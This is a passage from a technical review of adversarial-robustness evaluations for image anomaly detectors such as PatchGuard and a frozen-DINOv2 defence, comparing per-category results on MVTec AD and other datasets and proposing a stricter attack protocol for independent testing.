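COBRA's figures are also for an attack budget of 2/255. Khan and Krawczyk point out that their method achieves a similar result on MVTec AD at 8/255, a budget four times as large. COBRA does far worse than their method at 8/255, but it was not trained for attacks of that size. No single budget is fair to both methods, so a comparison should show each one's results over the whole range of budgets.

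The tests also differ in how thoroughly they search for adversarial perturbations. Mirzaei and colleagues run 1,000 steps from each of ten random starting points, Khan and Krawczyk run 20 steps from a random start, and Nafez and colleagues define their 1,000-step attack as starting from the original image.

### What the averages hide

PatchGuard averages 71.1% for detection under attack on MVTec AD, but it scores 90.6% on toothbrushes and only 43.2% on carpet. Its carpet score on clean images is 83.9%, so the attack reduces detection from useful to worse than guessing. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well PatchGuard withstands attacks on carpet images.

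The supplement gives separate results for 52 product categories in six datasets. Five categories score below 50% under attack: carpet, one kind of macaroni in VisA (42.3%), metal tubes in MPDD (42.8%), a pink flowered fabric in WFDD (33.0%) and a striped texture in DTD-Synthetic (42.5%). The pink fabric scores only 52.3% even without an attack, so PatchGuard hardly works on it.

Localisation is steadier, at least in pixel AUROC, the only localisation measure that Nafez and colleagues report. The lowest pixel AUROC under attack in these categories is 53.7%, again for carpet.

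With four normal images in its memory bank, the frozen-DINOv2 defence scores below 50% on four categories across MVTec AD and VisA: screws (24.1%), cashews (43.5%) and both kinds of macaroni (46.9% and 38.9%). Results also vary with the choice of images. For hazelnuts, detection under attack averages 54.0% over three choices, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points. PatchGuard's category results include no measure of variation, so some of its high and low values may also be partly due to chance.

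### A test that would settle the doubts

A better test would use existing methods and datasets. An independent team could run it as follows:

1. Fix one trained model per method and release its weights, the attack code and every image's scores. Repeat the training at least three times to measure how much the results vary.
2. Run separate attacks on the image score and the map. The first should target the raw score, before any function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The second should average normal and defective patches separately. Report detection and localisation under both.
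3. Use 10, 100 and 1,000 steps with ten random starts, and include the unmodified image among the candidates. For detection, keep the worst score found for each image by any attack.
4. Attack the same model at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128/255, starting each search from the previous result as well as from scratch. Add Euclidean budgets up to at least 3.5 for images of 224 × 224 pixels.
5. For a defence with several parts, attack all of them together and increase the number of random draws until the result stops falling. Train any stand-in for a memory bank on purified and artificially defective tokens too. Always include the blind attack's images among the candidates.
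6. Run Square Attack on the detector's real score, and let it continue after an image crosses the threshold.
7. Report AUROC and PRO for every category. Also set the threshold so that 5% of clean normal images cause a false alarm, and report how many attacked defects then get through.

*Auto-ART* automates some of this screening for classifiers. Its settings include a threshold of 0.15 for the gap between white-box and black-box results, and a measure of whether the attack has converged. An anomaly detector would need its own thresholds, because a gap of 0.15 in accuracy is not equivalent to a gap of 0.15 in AUROC.

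The amount of computation is manageable. MVTec AD has 1,725 test images, so running 1,000 steps from ten starts on each image requires about 17 million gradient calculations for one attack at one perturbation budget. At 300 calculations per second, that takes 16 hours. An evaluation could cover the full range of budgets with fewer starts and run the complete search only at 2/255 and 8/255.

For PatchGuard, the most important result would be detection under the attack on the raw image score. If detection stays near 70% on MVTec AD and the capsule result falls below its clean value, the published claim holds up well. A drop to 50% or lower would mean that the attack on the map had missed much of the weakness. For the frozen-DINOv2 defence, the main comparison is between Square Attack and the gradient attacks. If Square Attack does more damage with the same budget, the defence is masking its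 gradients.
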